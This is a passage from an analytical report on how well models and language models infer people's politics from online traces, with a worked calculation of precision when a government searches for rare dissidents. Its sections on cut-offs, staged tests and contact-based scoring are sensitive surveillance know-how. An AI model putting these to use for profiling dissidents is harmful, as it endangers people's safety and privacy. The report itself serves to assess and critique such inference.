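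Classifying one person is harder than picking out the liberal from a liberal and a conservative, because the model has to compare the person's score with a cut-off instead of with the other person's score. Suppose three liberals have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three conservatives have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The liberal scores higher in eight of the nine liberal-conservative pairs, which is an AUC of 0.89. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies only four of the six people correctly, and the best cut-off classifies five correctly.

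AUC can be converted to accuracy only roughly, by assuming that the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 77% accuracy when the groups are the same size. In the Facebook sample, where 65% of labelled users were liberal, the best cut-off would give about 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for calling everyone a liberal.

### Reddit users and the forums they visit

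*Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study that used the forums where people post on Reddit. It covered about 91,000 users of r/PoliticalCompassMemes, a forum where people joke about rival ideologies. Users there display a label next to their name, usually based on an online test called the Political Compass, which has an economic scale from left to right and a "social" scale from libertarian to authoritarian. People can also label themselves centrist on either scale.

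The researchers recorded up to 1,000 recent posts and 1,000 recent comments per user and counted how often each person had written in each forum. They removed many of the most popular political forums and anyone with fewer than 50 comments. They then compressed the table of users and forums to 500 columns, fitted several kinds of model and tested them on a held-out 20% of users. Most models worked much better with a record of whether someone had ever written in a forum than with a count.

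For economic ideology, the share of people classified correctly was 82.38%. The abstract reports an accuracy of up to 90.63%, but that figure is the AUC. For social ideology, accuracy was 82.02% with forums alone and 83.09%, the figure in the abstract, when the model also used the text of people's comments. The table leaves out centrists and compares the best result for each type of data with the score for putting everyone in the largest group.

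| Scale and data | Accuracy | Largest group for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Economic, forums | 82.4% | 56.1% |
| Economic, comment text | 73.2% | 54.1% |
| Economic, both | 82.8% | 56.1% |
| Social, forums | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| Social, comment text | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| Social, both | 83.1% | 79.4% |

On the economic scale, the forum model made 60% fewer errors than guessing the more common label for every user. On the social scale it made only 14% fewer, because about 79% of these users were libertarians and always guessing "libertarian" left little room for improvement.

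The social model still did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.787. AUC compares one person from each group, so uneven group sizes don't inflate it, although Kitchener and colleagues say they make this figure untrustworthy. The model could rank people moderately well and still be of little use for picking out the minority. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a model with this AUC would find only about a quarter of the authoritarians at the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy.

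The economic result also depends on excluding economic centrists, who made up about 28,000 of the 81,000 users. With centrists included, accuracy fell to 57.7%, against 36.6% for always guessing the largest group. For predictions across all nine combinations of the two scales, accuracy was 34.8%, against 20.8% for the same baseline.

Kitchener and colleagues argue that an authoritarian government has the easier task of separating conformists from dissenters, with no noisy middle group. This seems to overstate the threat to privacy. Most populations include many indifferent or ambivalent people, and a government can't exclude them from the data in advance because it doesn't know who they are.

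### How non-political the forums were

In the study's abstract, the researchers attribute these predictions to activity in non-political forums alone, but their filter missed many political forums, and they acknowledge that they couldn't remove them all. In a separate analysis of the filtered data, they used an algorithm to list the forums most informative about economic ideology. The list includes forums where posting is already a fairly open sign of a person's politics, such as r/SandersForPresident, r/DemocraticSocialism, r/ConservativeMemes, r/prolife and r/gunpolitics.

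The list also includes r/Music, r/books, r/pokemon and a forum for the video game Animal Crossing, so ordinary interests probably contributed too. Right-wing users were more active in r/wallstreetbets, which is about risky investing, while left-wing users wrote more in forums about mental illness. The study doesn't separate non-political forums like these from the political ones on the list, so accuracy for truly non-political activity could be well below 82%. Rerunning the model after manually removing every political forum would show how far accuracy falls.

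The model needed a fairly long record to predict accurately. The researchers took about 7,000 users who had each written in at least 200 forums, and gave the model a random selection of each user's forums. Ten forums were too few to be useful. Accuracy passed 80% at around 80 forums, which is more than many Reddit users ever write in, and reached 81.5% at 100.

These users may also be unusually easy to classify, since people who join a forum to joke about ideology probably care more about politics than most and may choose more of their other forums to match their politics. The researchers point out that they could instead be harder to classify, because members of one forum may share a narrower range of interests. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since a few users might display an ideology to mock it.

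### Forum lists compared with language models reading text

Adding comment text to the forum records raised accuracy on economic views by less than half a percentage point, even though text alone scored well above the baseline. Kitchener and colleagues suggest that the two sources overlap, since a person who posts in a vegetarian forum will also use words such as "meat" and "dairy". They also suspect that members of r/PoliticalCompassMemes share so much slang that their vocabulary reveals less about their individual views.

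The comparison gave the forum records an advantage. The researchers used up to 2,000 posts and comments to record where someone wrote, but at most 100 comments to analyse what they wrote. They also analysed the text with older methods, which count words or average their meanings and mostly ignore how words combine. These methods can detect that someone often mentions guns, but have trouble telling whether the person wants to ban them.

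GPT-4o can make that distinction. In the test by Lee and colleagues, it scored 0.799 on Reddit users' general text and 0.722 after filtering. These scores are close to the 73% that Kitchener and colleagues got from text and a little below the 82% they got from forums. But the studies differ in almost every other way. They sampled different users, and one predicted party while the other predicted economic ideology. GPT-4o also had no training on the task, whereas the forum model was trained on tens of thousands of labelled people.

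The amount of data per person also differed. GPT-4o had text from an average of 21 general forums per user. With that few forums, Kitchener and colleagues' model would probably have done little better than its baseline. Language models may therefore have an advantage when there is little data per person, though part of that advantage could come from comments that state a political opinion.

One experiment could reconcile the two results. Researchers would predict the political beliefs of a single group of users in four ways: with a regression using only the list of forums, and with a language model using only that list, only the text, or both. They would remove the same political forums and stated opinions in every case, and vary the number of forums per person. If the language model did best with both, the text would be adding information that the forum list lacks. If the forum list alone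 did as well, a government would gain little by collecting people's comments. The Reddit data that Lee and colleagues collected could support most of this experiment, although about 2,000 users is a small training set for the regression.

### Followed accounts, browsing and purchases

The accounts a person chooses to follow can be more openly political than a forum about video games. *To follow or not to follow* analysed 276,008 German users of Twitter, now X. The study trained a neural network to reproduce who follows whom from a few numbers per user, and used those numbers as estimates of political opinion. They matched users' self-reported ideology and voting intentions more closely than a simpler linear model's estimates did. This match is an association across many users and doesn't show how often the estimates were right about individuals.

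This method needs no political labels to produce its estimates, so a government searching for dissidents could use it to place people on a map of opinion without a list of known opponents. The government would still need some labelled people to learn which part of the map contains the opposition, and the method might miss a cautious dissident who follows no opposition accounts.

*Parsimonious Data* (2017) predicted how people in a multiparty system intended to vote using only their likes on posts by politicians and parties, and found high accuracy. But someone who likes a party's posts has expressed a preference in public, so the result is weak evidence about how well unstated beliefs can be predicted.

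Likes for pages about everyday tastes appear to be much less informative. Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, describe a 2021 study by Praet and others in which political pages were the strongest predictors of Americans' ideology, while pages about sport, food and music had no significant effect. Political pages may therefore have contributed much of the 0.85 in the 2013 study.

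Browsing histories might be expected to reveal more than likes, because they include things people would never like in public. Kirkizh and colleagues tested this on 1,003 German volunteers who let a research company record their browsing for three months in 2019, about 19 million page visits in total. The volunteers also answered 15 survey questions on subjects such as immigration, climate change, populism and trust in institutions. The researchers sorted websites into categories such as shopping, travel and news, and used the number of visits in each category to predict the answers.

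The highest correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.15, for interest in politics, which isn't a political opinion. That correlation explains about 2% of the variation. The next highest was 0.13, for support for a democratic system, but it didn't pass a stricter test. For many questions, the predictions were no better than assuming that everyone gave the average answer. The same approach predicted age and gender better, so the data had some predictive value.

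The site categories may explain part of the failure. They group together newspapers with different politics, although which one a person reads could be the best clue in the record. A model that used individual sites might do better, but with only about 1,000 people and tens of thousands of sites, it would have few examples of each site. A single survey answer is also a noisier target than a party preference.

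A second German study had a similar result. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting voting behavior using digital trace data*, combined web browsing and phone use with survey answers from about 2,000 people eligible to vote in the 2017 federal election. They found that online activity did not predict people's reported voting well. Germany has more parties than the United States, and its parties may be less closely tied to lifestyle, so neither study rules out better results for Americans.

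The evidence that purchases predict political beliefs is weaker. Kirkizh and colleagues cite 2017 research that found a link between book purchases and ideology. Like the link between lattes and ideology, it may be too weak to classify one person, and a shopping history may contain few items that one party's supporters buy more often than another's.

### Giving the records to a language model

A language model can also read records of behaviour if someone first describes them in words. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When Ads Become Profiles*, using about 435,000 Facebook ads recorded by the browsers of 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. Facebook chooses ads partly from what it has learned about a user, so the ads could contain clues about people who never post anything.

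Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote a description of each ad, including its subject and any brands. It then used the descriptions from one browsing session to guess the user's characteristics, and summarised its reasons. Finally, it used all of a user's summaries to make an overall guess. For party preference, it chose from Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, another party or none.

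The model named the right party for 39.9% of the 891 volunteers, or 41.6% when the prompt included background on Australia. Guessing Labor for everyone would have been right for 37.2%, so the model got only about 25 to 40 more people right. Chen and colleagues call the model's results dramatically better than their baselines, but one of those baselines scored 3.1% because it apparently guessed the Coalition for everyone, and only 28 volunteers supported the Coalition.

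The model picked up some information about party. Its macro F1 was as high as 0.26, compared with 0.11 for always guessing Labor, but that is still far too low to profile an individual reliably.

Stronger models did no better on single sessions. On a sample of 100, GPT-5 identified the party correctly 25% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 32%. Six human annotators averaged 25%. The differences between models are small enough to be due to chance. The sample matched the make-up of the full group, so always guessing Labor would probably have beaten all of them. GPT-5 did much better on gender, at 76%, which suggests that it could read the ads but they contained too few political clues.

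Ads are a weak test of what a language model could infer from richer records. The same method could be used on a list of liked pages, forums or purchases, and a model might recognise an obscure item that was missing from a regression's training data. A limited search found no study that gives a current model such a list and compares the accuracy of its guesses about politics with that of a regression on the same people.

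### What Cambridge Analytica shows about accuracy

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app, mostly without their knowledge. It said it could use such data to target voters by personality. When the scandal broke in 2018, many people took it as proof that likes reveal a person's politics and can be used to swing elections.

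Kitchener and colleagues also say the affair demonstrates this potential, but the newspaper report they cite is about the company's boasts, and a company selling its services to campaigns has reason to exaggerate. Election results can't show whether the profiles were accurate either, because a campaign can win or lose regardless of how good its profiles are.

Studies of personality give some idea of how accurate the approach could have been. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between personality traits and predictions from social media, so the predictions accounted for about 8% to 16% of the variation in each trait.

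Inferring politics from predicted personality loses more information. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.4 with its prediction from likes and 0.2 with ideology. If the prediction carries no other information about ideology, its correlation with ideology will be only 0.08, the product of the two. A campaign that wanted to know people's politics would do better to predict them directly from likes, as Kosinski and colleagues did, or look up their party registration where the state publishes it.

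The Cambridge Analytica affair is much better evidence about access to data. One app collected records on millions of people who had never used it, because Facebook let apps gather information about their users' friends. A government that can compel a platform to hand over its records could get them without an app.

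## Checks on ordinary people outside the test samples

Political classifiers do much worse on ordinary people than on the outspoken people who make up most test samples. Two studies of Twitter users, from 2013 and 2017, found that methods that scored very well on politicians or committed partisans did only slightly better than chance on people who held moderate views or rarely discussed politics. Neither study used a language model, so both are better evidence about the test samples than about current technology. Two audits found that roughly a quarter to a third of the political labels companies had given to Americans were wrong.

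### Politicians, partisans and everyone else

By 2013, several papers had reported that programs could infer Twitter users' politics with more than 90% accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, suspected that these figures depended on who was in the samples, including the sample in an earlier paper of their own. They collected the latest 1,000 tweets from each member of three groups of Americans: 397 politicians, 1,837 people who named a party or ideology in their profile, and a group of "modest" users, who sometimes mentioned politics but didn't label themselves.

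Labelling the modest users was hard. The researchers started with 10,000 people and looked for tweets with political hashtags that politicians of both parties used about equally, because hashtags that favoured one party would have picked out people who were easy to classify. Five paid workers then read up to 10 of these tweets per person for 1,500 people. The sample included only people whose party at least three workers agreed on, about 3% of the original 10,000.

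A conventional classifier, trained and tested on each group separately, correctly classified 91% of the politicians, 84% of the self-declared partisans and 68% of the modest users (the paper's abstract gives 65% for the last group). About 60% of the modest users were Democrats, so always guessing "Democrat" would have been almost as accurate for that group.

Modest users were harder to classify because Democrats and Republicans among them talked about similar things. The topics associated with the two parties overlapped by 37% for politicians and 61% for modest users. Politicians also strongly favored their own side's hashtags, while modest users showed no such preference.

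Classifiers trained on one group and tested on another were right between 54% and 72% of the time. The paper's introduction says that a classifier trained on politicians classified only 11% of modest users correctly, but its table of results doesn't support that. With two parties, such a classifier would be useful, because reversing its answers would make it right 89% of the time.

The 68% score may still be too high for ordinary users, because the modest sample included only people whose politics the workers could tell from a handful of tweets. Nobody knows how the classifier would have done on the other 97%. However, some of the workers' labels were probably wrong and the training sample was small, and both problems would have lowered the score.

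### Adding moderates

Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, got better labels by asking people directly. They paid 3,938 American Twitter users to take a survey, give their Twitter name and place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They dropped 399 people who chose "apathetic" or "other", who may have been the hardest to classify. For comparison, they also collected 13,651 overt partisans, who followed all four well-known politicians chosen from one side and none of the matching four from the other.

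Their classifier used the frequency of 500 clusters of related words in each person's tweets. The table gives its AUC for telling apart pairs of opposed groups. The last column roughly converts each AUC to accuracy for groups of equal size, under the same bell-curve assumption as for the Facebook likes.

| Groups compared | AUC | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overt liberal and conservative partisans | 0.891 | 81% |
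| Very liberal and very conservative | 0.785 | 71% |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.662 | 62% |
| Moderately liberal and moderately conservative | 0.581 | 56% |

When choosing among all seven positions, the best model was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always choosing the most common one. Most errors were only one point off, so the accuracy figure understates how close the model's guesses were.

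These participants weren't a random sample of Americans either. About two-thirds were women, their average age was 31, and few were very conservative. But they weren't chosen for showing their politics in public, so they are a much better guide to ordinary users than the overt partisans.

A language model might recover some of the lost accuracy, partly because it doesn't have to be trained on one group of users and then tested on another. But it is still limited to what the text contains, and a moderate's tweets about dinner may contain very little political information. A limited search found no study that repeats either check with a language model. The closest is the study of Australian Facebook ads, in which Gemini was barely more accurate than always guessing Labor.

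### Labels that companies actually use

American campaigns buy "voter files", databases that combine official voting records with consumer data. About half of American adults live in states that don't register voters by party, so vendors estimate party from demographics, voting history and other records. Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues (2018), in *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, checked these estimates for the Pew Research Center. They gave five vendors the names, addresses and other details of 3,985 members of Pew's survey panel, and compared each vendor's estimates with the party each panelist had named in a survey.

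On average, the vendors correctly identified the party leaning of 67% of the people they found, with a range from 59% to 76%. This is a modest result for companies that could look up party registration in many states. The most accurate file correctly identified 85% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The least accurate classed 20% of people as independents, although only 3% said they leaned towards neither party.

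These figures leave out people whom the vendors couldn't find. The most accurate file contained 79% of the panelists, so it gave the right party for only about 60% of the whole panel. The vendors were more likely to miss people who were young, Hispanic or unregistered, or who had recently moved.

Facebook has also assigned political labels, which it showed to users on a page about their advertising preferences. In *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, Hitlin and Rainie (2019) had a representative sample of 963 American users look at this page in the autumn of 2018. About half (51%) had a political label. Of these, 73% said the label described them very or somewhat accurately, and 27% said it was not very or not at all accurate. Moderates were the most likely to call their label inaccurate (36%), followed by conservatives (25%) and liberals (20%).

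This was a lenient test. People judged a label they had already been shown, and someone on the moderate right might have accepted either "moderate" or "conservative". Facebook also didn't label everyone. If it skipped the people it knew least about, labelling them would have produced more errors. Some of the correct labels may have required no real inference, because Facebook used information people had provided themselves, including pages they had liked.

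Both audits are years old, and the companies may have better methods now. But the companies made many mistakes even with far more data than a few comments.

### People who disclose their politics

Fewer than 5% of people clearly state their political preference online, according to research cited by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues. Test samples consist largely of people who state their preference or reveal it through the accounts and forums they choose. These people also talk about politics much more than others do. Political words made up 2.6% to 3% of everything overt partisans tweeted, compared with 0.76% for survey participants at either political extreme and 0.36% for moderates.

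Testing models only on people who disclose their politics inflates reported accuracy. Suppose a model correctly infers the politics of 80% of people who disclose them and 60% of those who don't. Its accuracy would be 80% in a test of the first group, but 61% in a population where 5% of people disclose.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the users they studied are more willing than average to signal their political alignment. They checked whether people whose comments were especially popular in the partisan forums were easier for GPT-4o to classify, and found little difference. That is mildly reassuring, but everyone in the comparison had chosen to comment in a partisan forum.

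Researchers could run a better test by recruiting people through a general survey, asking them privately about their politics, and collecting their posts with permission. They could then compare the model's accuracy on people who disclose their politics online and people who don't. This test could still miss people who hide their views from a repressive government, because they might not trust the survey.

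### Forum membership as a stand-in for belief

Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users by the partisan forum they commented in, and dropped those whose comments had a negative average score. This removed only 11% of commenters in r/Conservative and 4% in r/democrats, so some people who came to argue may have remained. A Democrat whose polite comments in r/Conservative got a few more upvotes than downvotes would have counted as a Republican.

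The researchers' own check of the labels used only 50 comments. Their majority verdict was right 92% of the time, but with a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

Random errors in the labels make a model look less accurate than it is. If a model is right about 75% of people and 8% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be 71%. It will match the label for 69% of people because both are right, and for another 2% because both are wrong.

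Errors that the model shares with the labels inflate its measured accuracy. In Cohen and Ruths's study, workers labelled politically modest users by reading their tweets, which the classifier also used. If a sarcastic tweet led both to the same wrong label, the classifier's answer counted as correct. Similarly, a model that recognises the slang of r/Conservative could score well on people who spend time there, whatever they believe.

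Researchers could find out which effect is larger by privately asking a few hundred of the labelled Reddit users how they vote, then scoring the model's guesses against both the forum labels and the answers. If the guesses matched the forum labels more often than they matched the answers, the forum labels would be inflating the model's measured accuracy.

### Political opinions in supposedly non-political text

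Lee and colleagues' scores overstate how well a model infers unstated beliefs, because many of the supposedly general texts contained political opinions. The scores may still be a fair guide to what a police officer could learn from an entire account, since the officer would read the political comments too.

The 2017 Twitter study also shows how much classifiers depend on political talk. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues repeated their tests using only 234 political terms. The AUC was 0.972 for overt partisans, 0.785 for the two extremes, 0.679 for liberals and conservatives, and 0.590 for the moderate pair. Each score was at least as high as the one from 500 clusters of words covering people's whole vocabulary, so a short list of political words captured most of what this kind of classifier could find.

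Everyday vocabulary did contain some information about people's politics. The researchers predicted how far left or right people were, leaving out those in the exact middle. Predictions from word clusters had a correlation of 0.300 with people's answers, compared with 0.256 for predictions from political terms. Religious words such as "praying" and "church" were among the best signs of conservatism. Combining every type of feature raised the correlation to 0.369, meaning the predictions explained about 14% of the variation in people's answers. A language model may get more out of everyday words than these methods did, but nobody seems to have measured this.

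Researchers could measure how much stated political opinions contribute to a model's accuracy by testing it on two edited versions of the same accounts. For the first version, people who don't know the writers' politics would delete every stated political opinion. For the second, the researchers would delete the same amount of text at random, since having less text can itself lower accuracy. The difference between the model's scores on the two versions would be the contribution of stated opinions.

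### Guessing age, sex or ethnicity instead

A model may work out that a writer is probably a young woman in a city, and answer "Democrat" because many young women in cities are Democrats. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) argues that language models implicitly map context, including demographic signals, to plausible beliefs and choices, and uses that mapping to reconstruct how groups vote.

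A model can get a respectable score by guessing from demographics, without any insight into individuals. Suppose a sample contains 100 young women, of whom 65 are Democrats, and 100 older men, of whom 65 are Republicans. A model that detects only age and sex could guess each group's majority party and be right about 130 of the 200 people, or 65%. It would make the same guess for everyone in a group, so it would be wrong about every Republican woman and every Democratic man.

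A score that relies on demographic cues overstates how well the model infers beliefs, especially those of people who disagree with their own demographic group. The score may also fall in a population where age and sex are less closely related to politics. It isn't false, though, because demographic cues are legitimate evidence.

The older results almost certainly rely to some extent on demographic differences. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues deliberately left age and sex in their prediction tests as useful signals. Their very conservative participants were 44% male, compared with 35% of all participants, and had an average age of 35, compared with 31 overall. Igielnik and colleagues think that voter files identify Democrats better than Republicans partly because a large majority of Black Americans favour the Democrats.

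Asking a language model whether it used a demographic shortcut may not reveal whether it did. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), researchers gave models conversations containing material stereotypically associated with a social group, and looked for assumptions about the user in the models' internal activity. They found that models inferred demographic traits from this material, but when asked directly about the user, the models mentioned the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers.

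Models also seem to exaggerate how closely identity and opinion are related. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had models answer survey questions as if they were particular Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real people, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models.

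The study tested whether models infer opinions from politics, not politics from opinions. If they make the same mistake in the other direction, they would treat a complaint about a bank as strong evidence of how the writer votes. This would make a model overconfident when it has only one cue, but wouldn't change its guess. If several cues conflict, the model could give too much weight to the most stereotypical one and reach the wrong answer.

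*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) uses an idea from cognitive science to study such stereotypes. People tend to judge by what seems typical of a group and neglect how common it is in that group. For example, lattes seem typical of liberals, but 84% of the liberals in the coffee survey chose something else.

Models can also be biased towards one political label by default. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models, given indirect prompts, labelled most people as liberal, often 80% or more of a demographic group, and usually labelled fewer than 10% as neutral. One of them, Command R+, classed 24.6% of men as conservative but only 4.4% of women. Such a default would lower accuracy in a balanced test by misclassifying conservatives, but would raise it in a sample of mostly liberal users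 without the model having learned anything about them.

The most direct way to check whether a model infers party support from demographics alone is to compare people who share an age group, sex, ethnicity and region but support different parties. An AUC of about 0.5 within these groups would mean that it does, while an AUC well above 0.5 would mean that it also uses other information in the text.

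### Test data that the model has already seen

A model may have been trained on the test posts, possibly along with the members' party labels. The Debate.org data are public and include members' self-declared party, and the companies that trained GPT-4o and Llama haven't disclosed what text they used. Any memorized profiles would inflate the scores.

The results give little sign that contamination had a large effect. Lee and colleagues collected their Reddit users' recent comments in September 2024, after the release of the version of GPT-4o they tested, so the latest comments can't have been in its training data. The model scored about as well on single general texts from Reddit (0.606) as on those from Debate.org (0.619). The two sites differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against contamination.

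Contamination will be a bigger problem for anyone who repeats the test with newer models, because Lee and colleagues have published a processed version of their dataset, which could end up in later training data. A clean test would use posts written after a model's training data ended, by people whose politics had never been published. The testers would also have to turn off web search, because otherwise the model could look up a writer's other posts instead of inferring their politics from the ones it was given.

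### Cues that go out of date or don't travel

Political cues can lose their meaning quickly. In 2012, #obamacare and #jobsact were among the ten hashtags that American politicians used most, but a classifier trained on them would rarely find them in recent tweets. A cue can also come to suggest the opposite view or become ambiguous. Mentioning a Tesla probably suggested left-leaning views when the cars appealed mainly to environmentalists, but that became less clear after the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, backed Donald Trump in 2024.

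Language models can use far more cues than a fixed list of hashtags provides, but their training data also has a cut-off date. A test with posts from before that date could overstate how accurate a model will be on posts written a year later. Testing one model on the same people's posts from before and after its cut-off would show how fast its accuracy declines.

Differences between countries are harder to assess because the tests on Debate.org, Reddit and Twitter posts involved mainly or only Americans. The weak results from German browsing histories and Australian ads could mean that political cues are less informative outside the United States, but the different kinds of data used in those studies could also explain the results.

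*When Synthetic Users Fail*, which also used questions from the multi-country World Values Survey, found that two Claude models and the larger of its Llama models exaggerated how much a person's country determines their opinions. A model that treats nearly everyone in a country as thinking alike would be bad at identifying the minority who don't.

Models' scores on text by Americans therefore probably overstate how accurate they are in most other countries, though not all. Where parties divide along ethnic or religious lines, as in Northern Ireland, the name of someone's school may reveal more about their politics than anything an American says about cars.

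A proper comparison would recruit people in several countries, ask them the same political questions, and give the same model their posts in the original language. It should include at least one English-speaking country besides the United States. If accuracy dropped there too, the likely cause would be the model's reliance on American cues. If it dropped only in countries where people speak other languages, the model might be worse at reading those languages.

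## The arithmetic of searching for a rare group

A test that classifies 80% of people correctly can be wrong about 96% of those it flags if only 1% of the population belongs to the target group. Nonmembers outnumber members by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among nonmembers produces far more false flags than correct ones. Flagged people are still about four times as likely to belong to the group as people picked at random, which may be enough to make the test useful to a government that can easily check them.

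### A search of one million people

GPT-4o's macro F1 on Reddit users' general text was 0.799. If the classes are balanced and the model does equally well on both, a score of 0.80 means roughly 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate. Suppose a government uses a test with those rates to look for hidden dissidents among one million people, 1% of whom are dissidents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
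|---|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Others | 198,000 | 792,000 | 990,000 |
| Total | 206,000 | 794,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags 80% of the 10,000 dissidents and 20% of the 990,000 others. It therefore flags 206,000 people, of whom 8,000 are dissidents, so its precision is 3.9%. Overall, it classifies 800,000 people correctly, fewer than the 990,000 it would get right by labeling everyone loyal, although that would identify no dissidents.

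To get a general formula, write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Flagged dissidents are a share b × r of the population, and flagged others are a share (1 − b) × f, so:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, this is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.198), or 3.9%.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the test, the odds that a person is a dissident (the prior odds) are b to 1 − b, here 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, r ÷ f, which is how many times as likely the test is to flag a dissident as anyone else. Here the ratio is 80% ÷ 20%, or 4, so the odds after a flag are 4 to 99, which is 4 chances in 103, or 3.9% again. The ratio stays at 4 at any base rate, as long as the test's error rates don't change.

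| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds after a flag | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 4 to 999 | 200,600 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99 | 206,000 | 3.9% |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 12 to 7 | 380,000 | 63% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 500,000 | 80% |

The row that applies depends on the country and on what counts as opposition. When dissidents are rare, it is hard to identify that row from the number of people flagged, because the total differs by less than 3% between 1,000 dissidents and 10,000.

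The example probably overstates how well the test would work. When the researchers filtered out political-looking text, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.722, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 and a precision of 2.6% at the 1% base rate. That score also measured how well the model guessed the party of people who don't hide it.

### Using a stricter cut-off

The government could flag only the people with the highest scores. With 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 5,000 dissidents and 9,900 others. Raising the likelihood ratio to 50 would raise precision to 34%, but the search would miss 5,000 dissidents instead of 2,000.

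Raising the cut-off on the original test probably wouldn't achieve this. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the Facebook likes, a test with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate has an AUC of about 0.88. At a 1% false positive rate, it would have only 26% recall and 21% precision. A test would need an AUC of about 0.95 to reach 50% recall at that false positive rate.

American security agencies faced the same problem with the polygraph, or lie detector. Stephen Fienberg chaired a committee that reviewed its use for finding spies among government employees. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002) described a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A cut-off that caught eight spies would fail about 1,600 people. One that failed only about 40 innocent people would catch two spies. The committee found neither result acceptable.

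*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the committee's full report for the National Research Council, compares the 10,000 employees with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. For both groups, the committee assumed an AUC of 0.90, which it thought too optimistic for real polygraphs. Among the suspects, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the cut-off. Among the employees, 0.5% to 5% of those who failed would be spies. Across the ranges the committee examined, the base rate affected the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's cut-off or accuracy did.

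A government can therefore get much higher precision by first narrowing the search to people who are more likely to be dissidents, such as those who attended a banned vigil. If 30% of the attendees were dissidents, the original test would have 63% precision among them, but the narrower search would miss every dissident who did not attend.

### Adding a second test

Suppose the government gives the 206,000 flagged people a second test with the same 80% recall and 20% false positive rate, and the two tests make independent errors. The second test flags 6,400 of the 8,000 remaining dissidents and 39,600 of the 198,000 others. Precision rises to 13.9%, because the test again multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a dissident by 4, from 4:99 to 16:99. A third independent test would raise precision to 39%, but the three tests together would miss almost half of the dissidents.

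Doctors screen for cancer in stages like this. The National Research Council describes the usual design as a cheap first test with a low cut-off, such as a mammogram, followed by a more accurate test that is more expensive or invasive, such as a biopsy. It warns that calculating their combined accuracy requires the tests to be independent.

Here, two results are independent if, among dissidents and separately among everyone else, the first doesn't help predict the second. Two readings of the same text don't meet this condition. If a loyal man's complaints about a local official make him look like a dissident, they will probably do so again when the model rereads them. In the extreme case, the second reading flags the same 206,000 people and precision stays at 3.9%. If it flags 95% of the dissidents and 90% of the others among those 206,000, precision rises only to 4.1%.

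Switching to another model may not help much either, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Checking one model's answer against another's may therefore become less useful as models improve.

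Their simulation of hiring is closer to a search for dissidents. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. In a political search, every model could similarly misjudge a loyal person because of their writing style.

More recent studies have found similar patterns in other tasks:

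- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough numerical estimates. The average errors of any two models on each question had a correlation of about 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.
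- *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model, when judging a teammate in the card game Hanabi, were all wrong together far more often than independent errors would predict.

None of these studies tested political inference, but GPT-4o also seemed to repeat its errors across bland texts by the same Reddit user.

A useful second stage needs new information, such as phone records, an informer's report or the person's contacts. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, simulated a search for terrorists that used people's contacts. They put people into groups of five, made everyone in 2% of the groups a terrorist, and gave each person an imperfect suspicion score. Averaging each person's score with their contacts' scores greatly reduced false positives without losing true ones, because an innocent person with a high score usually had contacts with low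 scores.

Jensen and colleagues point out that the method gives almost no advantage in finding people who have no contact with others like them, which would include a dissident who has told nobody their views. The method also assumes that errors don't cluster. Members of a family often share a dialect, a religion and a set of grievances, so a model could wrongly flag all of them, and each would then make the others look more suspicious.

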